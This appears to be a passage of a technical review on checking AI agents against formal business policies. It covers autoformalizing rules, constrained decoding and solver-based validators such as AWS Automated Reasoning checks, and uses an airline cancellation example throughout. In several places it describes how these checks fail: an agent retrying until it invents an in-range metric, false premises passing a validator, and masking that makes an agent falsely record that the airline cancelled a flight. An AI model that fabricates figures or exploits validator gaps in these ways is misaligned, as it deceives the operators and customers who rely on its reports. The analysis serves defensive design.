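The condition on metrics has a serious flaw, because the ontology's ranges are healthy ranges, the values a well-run business should have. For example, an insurer's combined ratio is its claims and expenses as a share of its premiums. If the healthy range is 90% to 100% and this year's figure is 108%, the check rejects an accurate report of 108% but accepts an invented 97%. If the software makes the agent try again after each failure, the agent may keep trying until it produces a false number within the healthy range.

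A better check would compare the figure with the company's accounts. The healthy range could still help answer questions about what is normal, and a separate range of possible values could catch a negative ratio. The same flaw affects the "metric accuracy" score in Tuan and Sanyal's 1,800-run experiment, where a high score shows only that the figures were plausible.

The other conditions mostly test vocabulary. "HIPAA allows us to publish patient records" passes because it names a real framework. "Your supervisor has approved the refund" can match the approval pattern even if nobody approved anything. For the 30-hour booking, the statement "you can cancel this basic economy ticket" also meets all four conditions, because none of them covers an eligibility rule. Only the logical test could catch this error, and the ontology would have to contain the rule.

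The definition and the logical test can also give different results. An answer that uses a term the ontology doesn't define fails the definition but passes the logical test, because nothing in the ontology contradicts it. Tuan and Sanyal haven't built the validator, so they haven't yet had to choose between the two.

### Letting a language model write the rules

Formalizing a long policy by hand takes a lot of work. One group of researchers wrote an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, but hand-coded only 23 of them. Language models can produce formulas much faster, though their first attempts are unreliable. In a test from *Know Your Limits* (2026), models wrote solver code for legal reasoning problems and had three chances to fix code that didn't run. The share of wrong classifications ranged from 25.5% for a Claude model to 63.2% for a Llama model.

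Some errors are visible in a rule's structure. Yu and colleagues had an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters translate the policies of τ²-bench into rules for a gate. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 (36.7%) had a structural defect, as did 7 of 53 (13.2%) for the retail shop. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user first. The model's rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool.

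Yu and colleagues' program repairs or rejects such rules without using a model. It checks, for example, whether a rule blocks the only tool that could satisfy it, and whether it reads an argument that the tool doesn't have. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and 6 of its 91 candidate rules read missing arguments. The language model can also only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, rather than choose freely between permitting and forbidding. This restriction eliminated rules that blocked exactly the permitted cases.

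Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a loop of generation and criticism for the 88-rule medical policy:

1. A program derives a Cedar schema, which lists the allowed types and actions, from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and the schema.
3. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, names that are not in the schema, rules that conflict and rules that can never have an effect.
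4. A "soft critic", built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text.
5. The generator receives the criticism and tries again.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through the finished rules. Among runs on non-adversarial tasks, 259 included an attempt to change a medical record, and the rules blocked 253 of them. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to get confirmation and to restate the patient's identity before writing. Those requirements are in the policy, so the blocks may be correct. But a set of rules that blocked every change would have scored even higher, and they didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete or how many of the rules were faithful translations.

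AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, comes closer to measuring translation errors. It splits the policy into small pieces and has a reviewer, a person or another model, approve each one. From the approved pieces it calculates a floor, the requests the final policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most it may allow. For basic economy, the floor would include an unflown ticket the customer bought ten hours ago, and the 30-hour ticket would lie above the ceiling. A model then writes the complete policy. If the policy allows something above the ceiling or denies something in the floor, Cedar's solver returns a concrete example and the software instructs the model to tighten or loosen the rules.

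On 200 test cases with known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an exactly equivalent policy in 178 (89%). GPT-6-Luna, the model AutoCedar used, did so in 132 (66%) when it wrote the policies directly. Three of AutoCedar's runs did not finish, and the other 19 produced a wrong policy that passed all of AutoCedar's checks. In all 19, the approved floor or ceiling was wrong, and in 17 the floor included requests that the correct policy denies. The test requirements were more explicit than most company policies because a model had written them from structured specifications.

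AutoCedar also ran on real requirements documents in healthcare, education and conference management. The vocabulary it created could express 270 of 316 requests, and AutoCedar decided 268 of those correctly. The choice of vocabulary can introduce an error. In one example, a rule lets band members download the tracks of their own album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", the policy lets members of any band download them. No later check can detect this because the schema cannot represent which band someone belongs to.

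Some conditions are hard to define exactly, such as whether an insurance policy covers a customer's reason for cancelling. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines program code with narrow questions for a small language model. One of its policies requires escalation when a user raises the same unresolved request at least three times. The model judges whether two messages make the same request, and code counts the repetitions. To improve the program, other models look for cases where it departs from the policy, and a "teacher" model labels those cases.

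With GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions, SCOPE classified 82% to 87% of cases correctly on three tasks and scored 0.78 on a fourth, where the score measured the overlap between two sets of labels. The same model scored between 0.38 and 0.60 on these tasks when it read the policy without SCOPE. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored higher than SCOPE on all four, from 0.82 to 0.94, but was less consistent. On the fourth task, its answer changed at least once across five runs in 37% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for two open-weight models running SCOPE's program. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the teacher model interprets the policy, since no formal tool checks it.

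### Finding a rule that is wrong

A solver has no access to the policy's intended meaning. If the formula leaves out the condition that insurance must cover the reason, the solver validly derives that every insured customer who has not flown may cancel. This error is more regular than a model's own errors because it recurs in every case of that type.

Checking the rules for contradictions seldom exposes errors in them. Hall and Eiers altered each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. For example, one original rule required the machine to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C, and the altered version required the opposite. All 64 altered sets were still free of contradictions. Comparing the altered rules with the originals exposed 63 of the changes, but an operator formalizing a policy for the first time has no correct original to compare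 with.

Repeated translation can at least show where the text is ambiguous. VERIMED has Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times at a high temperature, then uses the solver to check whether the versions are equivalent. The versions were not equivalent for 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%). One pair of requirements gave limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" milliliters per minute, and the translations differed on how to treat a flow of exactly 200. Translations of the cancellation rule would probably differ in the same way at exactly 24 hours.

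The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. Agreement shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but that interpretation may not be what the manufacturer intended, so VERIMED gives the result to a person for review. VERIMED does not flag a requirement that the model misreads in the same way all five times.

Round-trip translation is a way to check whether a rule loses meaning when a model translates it into logic. The model translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, then translates that English into logic again. A solver compares the two formal versions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The two versions agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending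 on the model and the area of law. After a model diagnosed and repaired the faulty step, they agreed for 78.9% to 94.7%.

None of the repairs fixed some rules, including those with exceptions, nested combinations of AND and OR, or thresholds that depend on another value. Such rules are common in insurance and refund policies.

Comparing the formal versions matters because two English texts can look alike even when the rules behind them differ. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, had models explain 587 AWS access policies and rebuild each one from the explanation. For reasoning models, explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were 90.7% to 96.0% similar. But the share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same requests ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%.

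A round trip can't detect an omission in the first translation. If that translation drops "and the reason is covered", the English version will mention only insurance, the second translation will match the first, and the check will pass. Amrollahi and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. They also used a separate model to compare the English texts. It found a mismatch in about 16% of the rules that had passed, though it makes mistakes too.

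Testing can catch the omission if the tests include the right case. The cancellation formula has five yes-or-no inputs, counting "age ≤ 1,440" as one, and therefore 32 combinations. The version without the coverage condition gives a wrong answer for only one of them: an unflown ticket, older than 24 hours, on a flight that is still running, with insurance that does not cover the reason. Ten different combinations chosen at random would miss it 69% of the time. For a rule this small, an operator can test all 32 and add bookings just under, at and just over 24 hours. The expected answers should come from a person who knows the policy, because a model that misread the rule may repeat the mistake in its tests.

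Rules can also be tested on records of past conversations. A telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. Yu and colleagues' system turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they are allowed. The rule had no structural defect, but the mistake became obvious when they replayed the rule on conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

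Replay is better at finding rules that block too much than rules that permit too much, and it can miss rarer errors. For example, the airline's ban on modifying basic economy flights became a rule that blocks the tool for updating flights. The replay did not flag this rule, though Yu and colleagues note that it is broader than the clause it came from. Another clause, which *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* quotes, allows basic economy customers to change cabin without changing flights, and agents use the same tool to make that change.

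Someone who knows the field still has to decide what the policy means. Automatic checks can reduce how much that person has to read. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a combination of model-based and fixed checks sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person. Reviewers' accuracy also depends heavily on how the rules are presented. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers asked people to review changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39% of the time when they read the policy code and 93% when they had a readable description of the requests it allowed. For the airline, this suggests showing the policy's owner sample bookings with the gate's decision on each, and asking which decisions are wrong.

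## Blocking rule violations while the text is being generated

A program that can evaluate a rule can apply it before the output is finished. Constrained decoding checks the text at every token and removes the continuations that would break the rule. This works well for rules about the form of a text, but the 24-hour cancellation limit is harder to enforce this way because it depends on a fact outside the text.

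### Masking tokens

The operator first describes the legal outputs with a grammar (a set of rules for building strings) or with a schema that software converts into one. During generation, a parser tracks how the text so far fits the grammar. Each new token then takes four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The parser determines which tokens could still lead to a legal output.
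3. The software masks all the others, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again, and draws a token.

If p(t | s) is the model's probability for token t after the text s, the masked probability of a legal token is

q(t | s) = p(t | s) / (the sum of p(u | s) over all legal tokens u)

An ordinary parser needs changes before it can do the second step. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a model's tokens don't line up with a grammar's symbols. For example, "cancel_booking" may be one symbol in the grammar, while the model writes it as "can", "cel" and "_booking". The parser therefore has to accept "can" as a possible start of "cancel_booking". Checking the model's whole vocabulary at every step takes time, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser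 Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation.

The mask acts on the model's probabilities, so an operator using a hosted model depends on what the provider supports. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested four hosted models for *The Format Tax* (2026) and could enforce JSON on all four, but other formats only on OpenAI's. Enforcement can also fail. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) reports that the software running gpt-oss-20b dropped the constraint and returned free text with no error message, so the finished output is worth checking too.

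### A three-token example

Suppose the airline's software expects a decision code, which is either "refuse", or "cancel" followed by a permitted ground. In this simplified example, the only permitted ground is "airline", meaning that the airline cancelled the flight. The customer with the 30-hour booking wants to cancel because their plans changed. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, and "cancel" and "refuse" 0.4 each.

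No legal code begins with "Sure", so the software masks it and divides the probabilities of "refuse" and "cancel" by their sum, 0.8, which makes them 0.5 each. "Refuse" is a complete code, but "cancel" must be followed by a reason. The model gives 0.9 to "plans", the true reason, and 0.1 to "airline". The grammar doesn't allow "plans", so the software masks it and the probability of "airline" rises to 1. As a result, in half of all runs the agent cancels the ticket and falsely records that the airline cancelled the flight.

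Rejecting whole outputs and generating again, as described earlier, gives a very different result:

| Output | Model alone | Masking each token | Rejecting whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" and whatever follows | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "cancel plans" | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| "cancel airline" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| "refuse" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

On its own, the model is ten times as likely to write "refuse" as "cancel airline", and rejection preserves that ratio. Masking changes the ratio because the parser checks only whether "cancel" has a legal continuation, not how likely the model is to write it, and the software can't go back once it has drawn "cancel".

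Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1, that share fell to 30%, because any output that began with 0 had to continue as 00000.

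### Correcting the distortion

Masking would match rejection if the software also multiplied each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely after that token, would produce a legal output. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. In the example, it is 0.1 for "cancel" and 1 for "refuse". The products are 0.04 and 0.40, and dividing them by their total gives 0.09 and 0.91, the same probabilities as under rejection.

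Calculating this chance exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, which is impractical for real outputs. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and adjusts its weights after each output it draws. Once it has drawn "cancel airline", it has recorded that 90% of the probability after "cancel" was on illegal continuations, so it lowers the weight of "cancel" to 0.1. With enough samples, its results converge on the correct distribution. However, *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to find each error separately, so it becomes slow when a model can make many different errors.

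In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on 1,000 outputs per grammar to predict from the parser's state how likely the model was to produce a complete output that the grammar allows. On average, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, measured by KL divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask switched on.

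All of these corrections restore the model's own preferences, including its mistakes. In the example, a perfectly corrected agent still makes the false cancellation in 9% of runs. Because a format with no place for the true answer makes a false one more likely, the airline could do better by adding "plans" to the grammar and having its software refuse any cancellation that gives that reason.

### Constraints built from facts and types

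A grammar built from data can cover facts as well as punctuation and field names. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), Luo, Zhao and colleagues restricted a model's reasoning to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as "JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile". For each question, their software collects all paths of one or two links that start from the people or things mentioned, and stores them in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. A small model then writes ten paths, choosing only tokens that stay on a branch, and proposes an answer after each. A larger model reads the paths and proposed answers, then gives the final answer.

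On a set of complex questions, every correct answer the model gave with the trie came with a path that exists in the graph, compared with only 48.1% of correct answers without it. The model answered about as many questions correctly either way. In one case without the trie, it correctly gave Russell's home town as Mobile after writing a path that placed his birth in Tampa.

The constraint applies to the path but not to the answer that follows it. With GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, the system still failed to give any correct answer to 24.2% of the complex questions. A real path may also fail to prove the answer. In one example that Luo and colleagues present as a success, the question is who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, and the path goes from him to his child and then to the child's other parent. The answer is right, but having a child together doesn't prove that two people are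 married. Similarly, a trie built from the airline's records could prevent the agent from misstating the booking time, but not from concluding that the ticket qualifies for cancellation.

Constraints on generated code can enforce the rules of the programming language. In TypeScript, each value has a type, such as number or string, and the compiler rejects programs that mix types incorrectly. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that type errors caused 94% of the compilation failures in code from open-weight models. The paper's system records the type of each variable and searches for ways to complete a half-written expression correctly. If a function needs a string and the model has written "num", a variable that holds a number, the system blocks the closing bracket but allows ".toString()", which converts the number to a string.

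This reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on one set of programming tasks and 52.1% on another. The share of newly written programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, since code can compile and still do the wrong thing. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

A June 2026 retest of the same six models reversed the earlier result for working programs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) found that the models usually did better without the type constraint. On one task set, Qwen-2.5-32B passed the tests for 82.3% of tasks without it and 72.3% with it. The paper attributes the loss to the constraint rejecting valid code, such as a call to a function defined further down. The model must then continue in ways it would otherwise rarely generate, and sometimes it keeps writing until it runs out of time. A syntax constraint that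 accepted all valid programs improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Versions that rejected some valid programs lowered results by as much as 97%.

Operators face the same risk if they leave a legitimate case out of a grammar. The mask then makes the model produce a different output without raising an error, whereas a validator with the same gap would produce a rejection that someone could investigate.

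### The 30-hour booking

A schema for the cancellation tool can guarantee that the model spells the function's name correctly and supplies a booking number in the right format. But it would not block the forbidden call for the 30-hour booking, because that call also fits the schema.

Adding the time limit to the schema can make things worse. The JSON Schema shown earlier, with its cap of 1,440 minutes, works as a validator, but using it as a mask can change the age the model writes. If the booking is 1,800 minutes old and the model writes one digit at a time, the software masks the final 0 after "180" because 1,800 is over the limit. The finished call gives an age of 180 minutes, or three hours, and passes.

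Software has to evaluate the rule before the model writes anything. It looks up the customer's bookings, uses the cancellation formula to decide which can be cancelled, and builds a grammar for that turn. The grammar allows "cancel" only when followed by the number of an eligible booking, and omits it if no booking is eligible. For the 30-hour booking, the agent can still refuse or transfer the customer to a person, but it can't produce the forbidden call. The software has to rebuild the grammar at every turn, because a booking that was 23 hours old when the conversation began may have passed the limit since. This resembles Babu and Iyer's state-aware tool filter, except that the mask also prevents calls to tools not on the list.

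This approach doesn't work for the agent's messages. A mask can block particular words, but an agent can promise a refund in countless ways, and any grammar loose enough for normal conversation will allow some of them.

Output that follows a grammar can still have unjustified content. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (April 2026), Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues had eight model versions repair a rule that predicts whether a self-driving system will stay in its lane. The original rule was wrong in 27 of 198 simulated runs, and all eight repaired rules matched every run. Experts then judged whether each condition in the new rules had a basis in the vehicle's specified operating conditions and the existing rules. The rules from GPT-5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both followed the grammar, but GPT-5 Instant's scored 0.7 out of 1 for validity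 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored 0.2.

In a typical error, a model changed "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8" with nothing to support the 8. Gaaloul and colleagues put the grammar in the prompt but did not mask tokens. One DeepSeek version broke the grammar by adding an extra pair of brackets. Masking would have prevented the brackets but not the 8, because the grammar permits that number. One rule is too few to rank the models, but the study shows that a rule can match the grammar and all the test data and still be unjustified.

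### Whether required formats harm reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format such as JSON makes models worse at working out an answer. Any harm could come from asking for the format in the prompt or from the mask that enforces it.

Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without a mask to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer hosted models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy from the request. However, when a mask forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of solving the problem.

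Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the cost depends on how close a task is to the limit of the model's ability. These are accuracy figures on hard competition mathematics, where the prompt requested JSON and no mask enforced it:

| Model | Free text | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
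| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that hit a length limit, but GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted when the limit was four times as high. Fan's format also required separate fields for each part of the reasoning, which may explain why Haiku did so much worse here than in Lee and colleagues' test. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, also dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on another mathematics competition, though the difference was only seven answers out of 133. The most relevant result for agents is that GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 10% when it had to respond with a tool call, because it went straight to the call without reasoning first.

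In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues defend masking. They prove that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the answer is legal and the prompt and reasoning stay the same, because the software only divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than one. In their tests, constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones given the same prompt and format. Constraints that also excluded impossible answers, such as those of the wrong length, brought gains of up to 17.4%.

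The decision-code example is consistent with this proof but shows why the proof may not reassure an airline. Masking raises the probability of the correct answer, "refuse", from 0.4 to 0.5, but it raises the probability of a false cancellation from 0.04 to 0.5. An accuracy score counts an unreadable output and a wrong one equally, but the airline can retry after an unreadable output, whereas it has to undo a false cancellation. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this danger in very small models and calls it "wrong answer, valid schema".

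The latest measurements, from November 2026, again suggest that the mask lowers accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, an older model. An early run measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy at only 27.2% because the test had cut off the model's reasoning. Some reported accuracy losses from formatting may be errors of this kind.

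Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a mask that applies while the model is reasoning, so part of the disagreement may come from when the constraint begins. Letting the model reason first helps in most of these studies. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. An airline's agent could likewise reason in ordinary text and switch on the mask only when a tool call begins. These tests mostly used mathematics, science questions and puzzles, so an operator would still need to compare masked and unmasked runs on its own policy cases.

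## Checking free-text answers against formal rules

A mask can't stop an agent from promising a refund in its own words, so a validator has to work on the finished answer. It translates the answer into the variables of the formal rules, and a solver checks the result. The solver is dependable, but a language model usually does the translation, and that step causes most of the difficulty.

### One answer, step by step

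Suppose the customer with the 30-hour booking asks to cancel, and the agent writes, "You booked this ticket 30 hours ago and haven't flown yet, so you can still cancel it. The refund will reach your card by Friday." The operator has turned the cancellation policy into the formula given earlier.

A language model first splits the answer into claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The customer booked 30 hours ago.
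2. The customer has not flown any part of the booking.
3. The customer may cancel.
4. The refund will arrive by Friday.

The model can miss a claim, such as "the customer may cancel". If that claim breaks the policy, the answer can still pass because the solver never tests it. Implied claims are especially easy to miss. "I've started on your refund" doesn't mention eligibility, but a customer would reasonably conclude that they are eligible.

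Next, the model maps the claims to variables and values. The booking's age and the unflown ticket are premises, meaning facts the answer relies on, and the permission to cancel is the conclusion:

```
premises:    age = 1800, flown = false
conclusion:  may-cancel = true
```

The rules have no variable for the date of a refund, so that claim goes unchecked. The model can also choose a wrong value. The variable "age" is in minutes, so if the model writes 30 instead of 1,800 for a 30-hour-old ticket, the ticket appears to be half an hour old and the cancellation passes the check.

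The answer doesn't mention insurance or whether the airline cancelled the flight, so other software has to supply those facts from the booking record. The verdict on "you may cancel" depends on which facts the solver receives:

| Facts given to the solver | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 hours old, not flown, flight still running, no insurance | The rules refute the claim |
| 30 hours old, not flown | The rules leave it open, since insurance might cover the reason |
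| 20 hours old, not flown | The rules prove the claim |
| 20 hours old according to the answer, 30 according to the record | The facts contradict each other |

An answer with a false premise is the most dangerous case. If the agent wrongly writes "you booked 20 hours ago, so you can cancel" and the validator takes the booking's age from the answer, the conclusion follows and the answer passes. A false booking time from the customer has the same effect. The operator can prevent this by always giving the validator the facts from the record, so that it detects the contradiction with the false premise.

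The solver first checks the rules and facts for contradictions. It then runs the two tests described earlier to see whether the rules and facts prove the claim or refute it. If they do neither, the claim remains undecided. When the claim contradicts the rules, the solver can also list the rules involved, so the software can report that the cancellation rule is responsible.

The rule "If the booking is unflown and at most 24 hours old, the customer may cancel" gives one ground for cancelling but doesn't exclude others. With only rules of this kind, the solver could neither prove nor refute the claim about the 30-hour ticket. The rule base must also state that a customer may cancel only if one of the listed grounds applies.

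After a bad verdict, the software can withhold the answer, replace it with a prepared refusal, or return the verdict to the agent for another try. Retrying carries a risk when the claim is open, because the feedback may describe a situation in which the claim would be true, such as the customer having insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The agent might then write "your insurance covers this, so you can cancel", and that answer passes unless the validator also has the insurance entry from the record.

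An answer can also break a policy by leaving something out. A solver detects an omission only if the conclusion no longer follows without the missing condition. Suppose the airline requires agents to warn customers that a cancellation is final. A message without the warning can still pass because it contains no false claim. The operator needs a separate rule requiring the warning in every message that confirms a cancellation. A program can check this easily if the warning has fixed wording.

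### Checking the translation

Some translation errors are easy to remove. In work on syllogisms, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* reports that about 22% of attempts to extract a problem for the solver Z3 failed, and that requiring structured output reduced the failure rate to almost zero. But a well-formed translation can still have the wrong meaning, as with the booking age of 30 minutes.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses linguistic analysis to derive a sentence's possible readings, and certifies a model's formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. It can abstain when the check is inconclusive. The certificate depends on the assumption that a person would accept every reading the analysis derives.

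Another approach is to check the reasoning behind an answer. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and uses Z3 to test whether that step follows from the premises so far. Each premise has to come from the supplied text or from common sense. In the airline example, this could expose a booking time that isn't in the record, provided the translation is right.

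### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks service is a validator of this kind. The operator uploads a policy document, and language models extract rules and a list of variables, each with a type and a description. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that links every rule to statements in the document. The report also gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. The operator then tests the rules on sample questions and answers, corrects them, and attaches an immutable version to the application.

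When the agent produces an answer, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and claims. A solver compares the translations, and the confidence score is the share of models whose translations have the same meaning. The operator chooses the minimum score. A higher minimum reduces wrong translations but leaves more answers without a verdict, and it doesn't help if all the models mistranslate a sentence in the same way.

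The models rely on the variable descriptions, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. If a variable counts months of service but its description is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" to 24. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that rewrites descriptions to reduce ambiguity, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). AWS also advises against computing values in the translation step, which is another reason for other software to supply the booking's age in minutes.

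The service can return seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises prove the claims | Send the answer and keep the proof for audits |
| INVALID | The rules and premises refute the claims | Block or rewrite the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims may be true or false, depending on facts not stated | Add the missing conditions, ask the customer or send the answer with a caveat |
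| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | Check the input, then the rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models' translations disagree too much | Ask for clarification or improve the descriptions |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds the service's capacity | Shorten the input or simplify the rules |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Add variables if the text is relevant |

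One answer can produce several findings, and the most severe one becomes the overall result. In decreasing order of severity, the findings are ambiguous translations, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID.

A VALID verdict covers only the claims that the models translated. If the agent correctly refuses to cancel but also promises a $200 voucher, the refusal can be VALID while the voucher promise goes unchecked. The service lists the passages it recognized but could not translate, and AWS recommends treating them as a warning. A claim that the models overlook altogether would not be on that list, and AWS doesn't state how often this happens.

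According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service operates in "detect mode". It returns a verdict but doesn't block anything, so the operator's own software has to act on the result. It accepts only English and needs the complete answer, so an agent can't show its text to the customer word by word while the check runs. It also checks text as received, even if someone has manipulated it.

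### What "up to 99%" measures

When the service became generally available in August 2025, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), worded the claim slightly differently, and neither announcement defines the figure.

The closest match is in a paper from that November. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report that the system reached 99.2% "soundness", which they define as

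soundness = 1 − (faulty answers approved / all answers checked)

Soundness counts only the mistake of approving an incorrect answer, so a validator that rejects everything has a soundness of 100%. The system approved only 15.6% of the correct answers, and it classified 42.7% of all answers correctly.

The paper's 15.6% "recall" is the share of correct answers that the system recognizes. Recall of violations, a different measure, was high, since the system withheld approval from 97.5% of the faulty answers.

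An, Bayless and colleagues repeated the test on more cases for a revised version of the paper, under the same title. They started from a set of questions about policy documents with answers checked by people. To create faulty answers, they removed a necessary condition, reversed the conclusion or combined contradictory answers. The set also included questions that the documents don't answer. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

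| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Faulty answers | 10 | 548 |

Soundness was 99.4%, since 10 of 1,689 decisions approved a faulty answer. But only 179 answers were approved, so 5.6% of the approved answers were faulty. "99% accuracy" in this test therefore does not mean that 99% of approved answers were correct.

The share depends on how many of the answers are faulty, which was a third here. If an airline's agent gave faulty answers 5% of the time and the system's error rates stayed the same, the system would approve about 1,430 of 10,000 answers, and only nine of those would be faulty. The other 8,570 or so would need rewriting or a person's attention, although about 8,080 of them would be correct.

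Much of this caution comes from requiring all three translations to agree. With a single translation, the system approved 317 correct answers instead of 169, but also 27 faulty ones instead of 10. The three translations take 5 to 15 seconds on average.

The rules in this test also came from the language model without human review. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. The system then approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 faulty ones, down from two. About two-thirds of the test cases had been available during the corrections, so the system might do worse on new questions.

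One problem in that policy was that a general rule and its exception appeared in different parts of the document. The general rule denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while the later exception grants one to passengers who were denied boarding. When given a correct answer about a passenger denied boarding, the system returned IMPOSSIBLE because the two rules contradict each other in that case. Checking whether all the rules can be true together would not find this conflict, because the rules are consistent as long as nobody is ever denied boarding on a flight that operates.

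An and colleagues argue that withholding approval isn't a failure, because the agent can revise the answer or pass the case to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. But the system itself decided which answers were VALID, so the result doesn't show that 46% were correct. Revision succeeded within five rounds for 83% of INVALID answers and 69% of SATISFIABLE ones, but for none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones, where the problem is often in the rules.

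The faulty answers were also artificial, made by removing or reversing conditions, and An and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may not reproduce the errors language models make. Most of the researchers work for AWS, so an independent test on errors from real model output would be more convincing.

### Checking medical-device reports

Sigloch and Benzmüller's system for medical-device reports, HAIMEDA, checks both its input and its output. It checks the output by comparing the finished text with the material the expert supplied, without translating the text into logic. A program extracts each date, number and identifier and looks for a match in that material, treating "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date. For whole statements, HAIMEDA combines five measures of similarity, including the number of shared words and the closeness of the sentences' embeddings (lists of numbers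 that represent their meaning).

| Item | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input conditions | Logic | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
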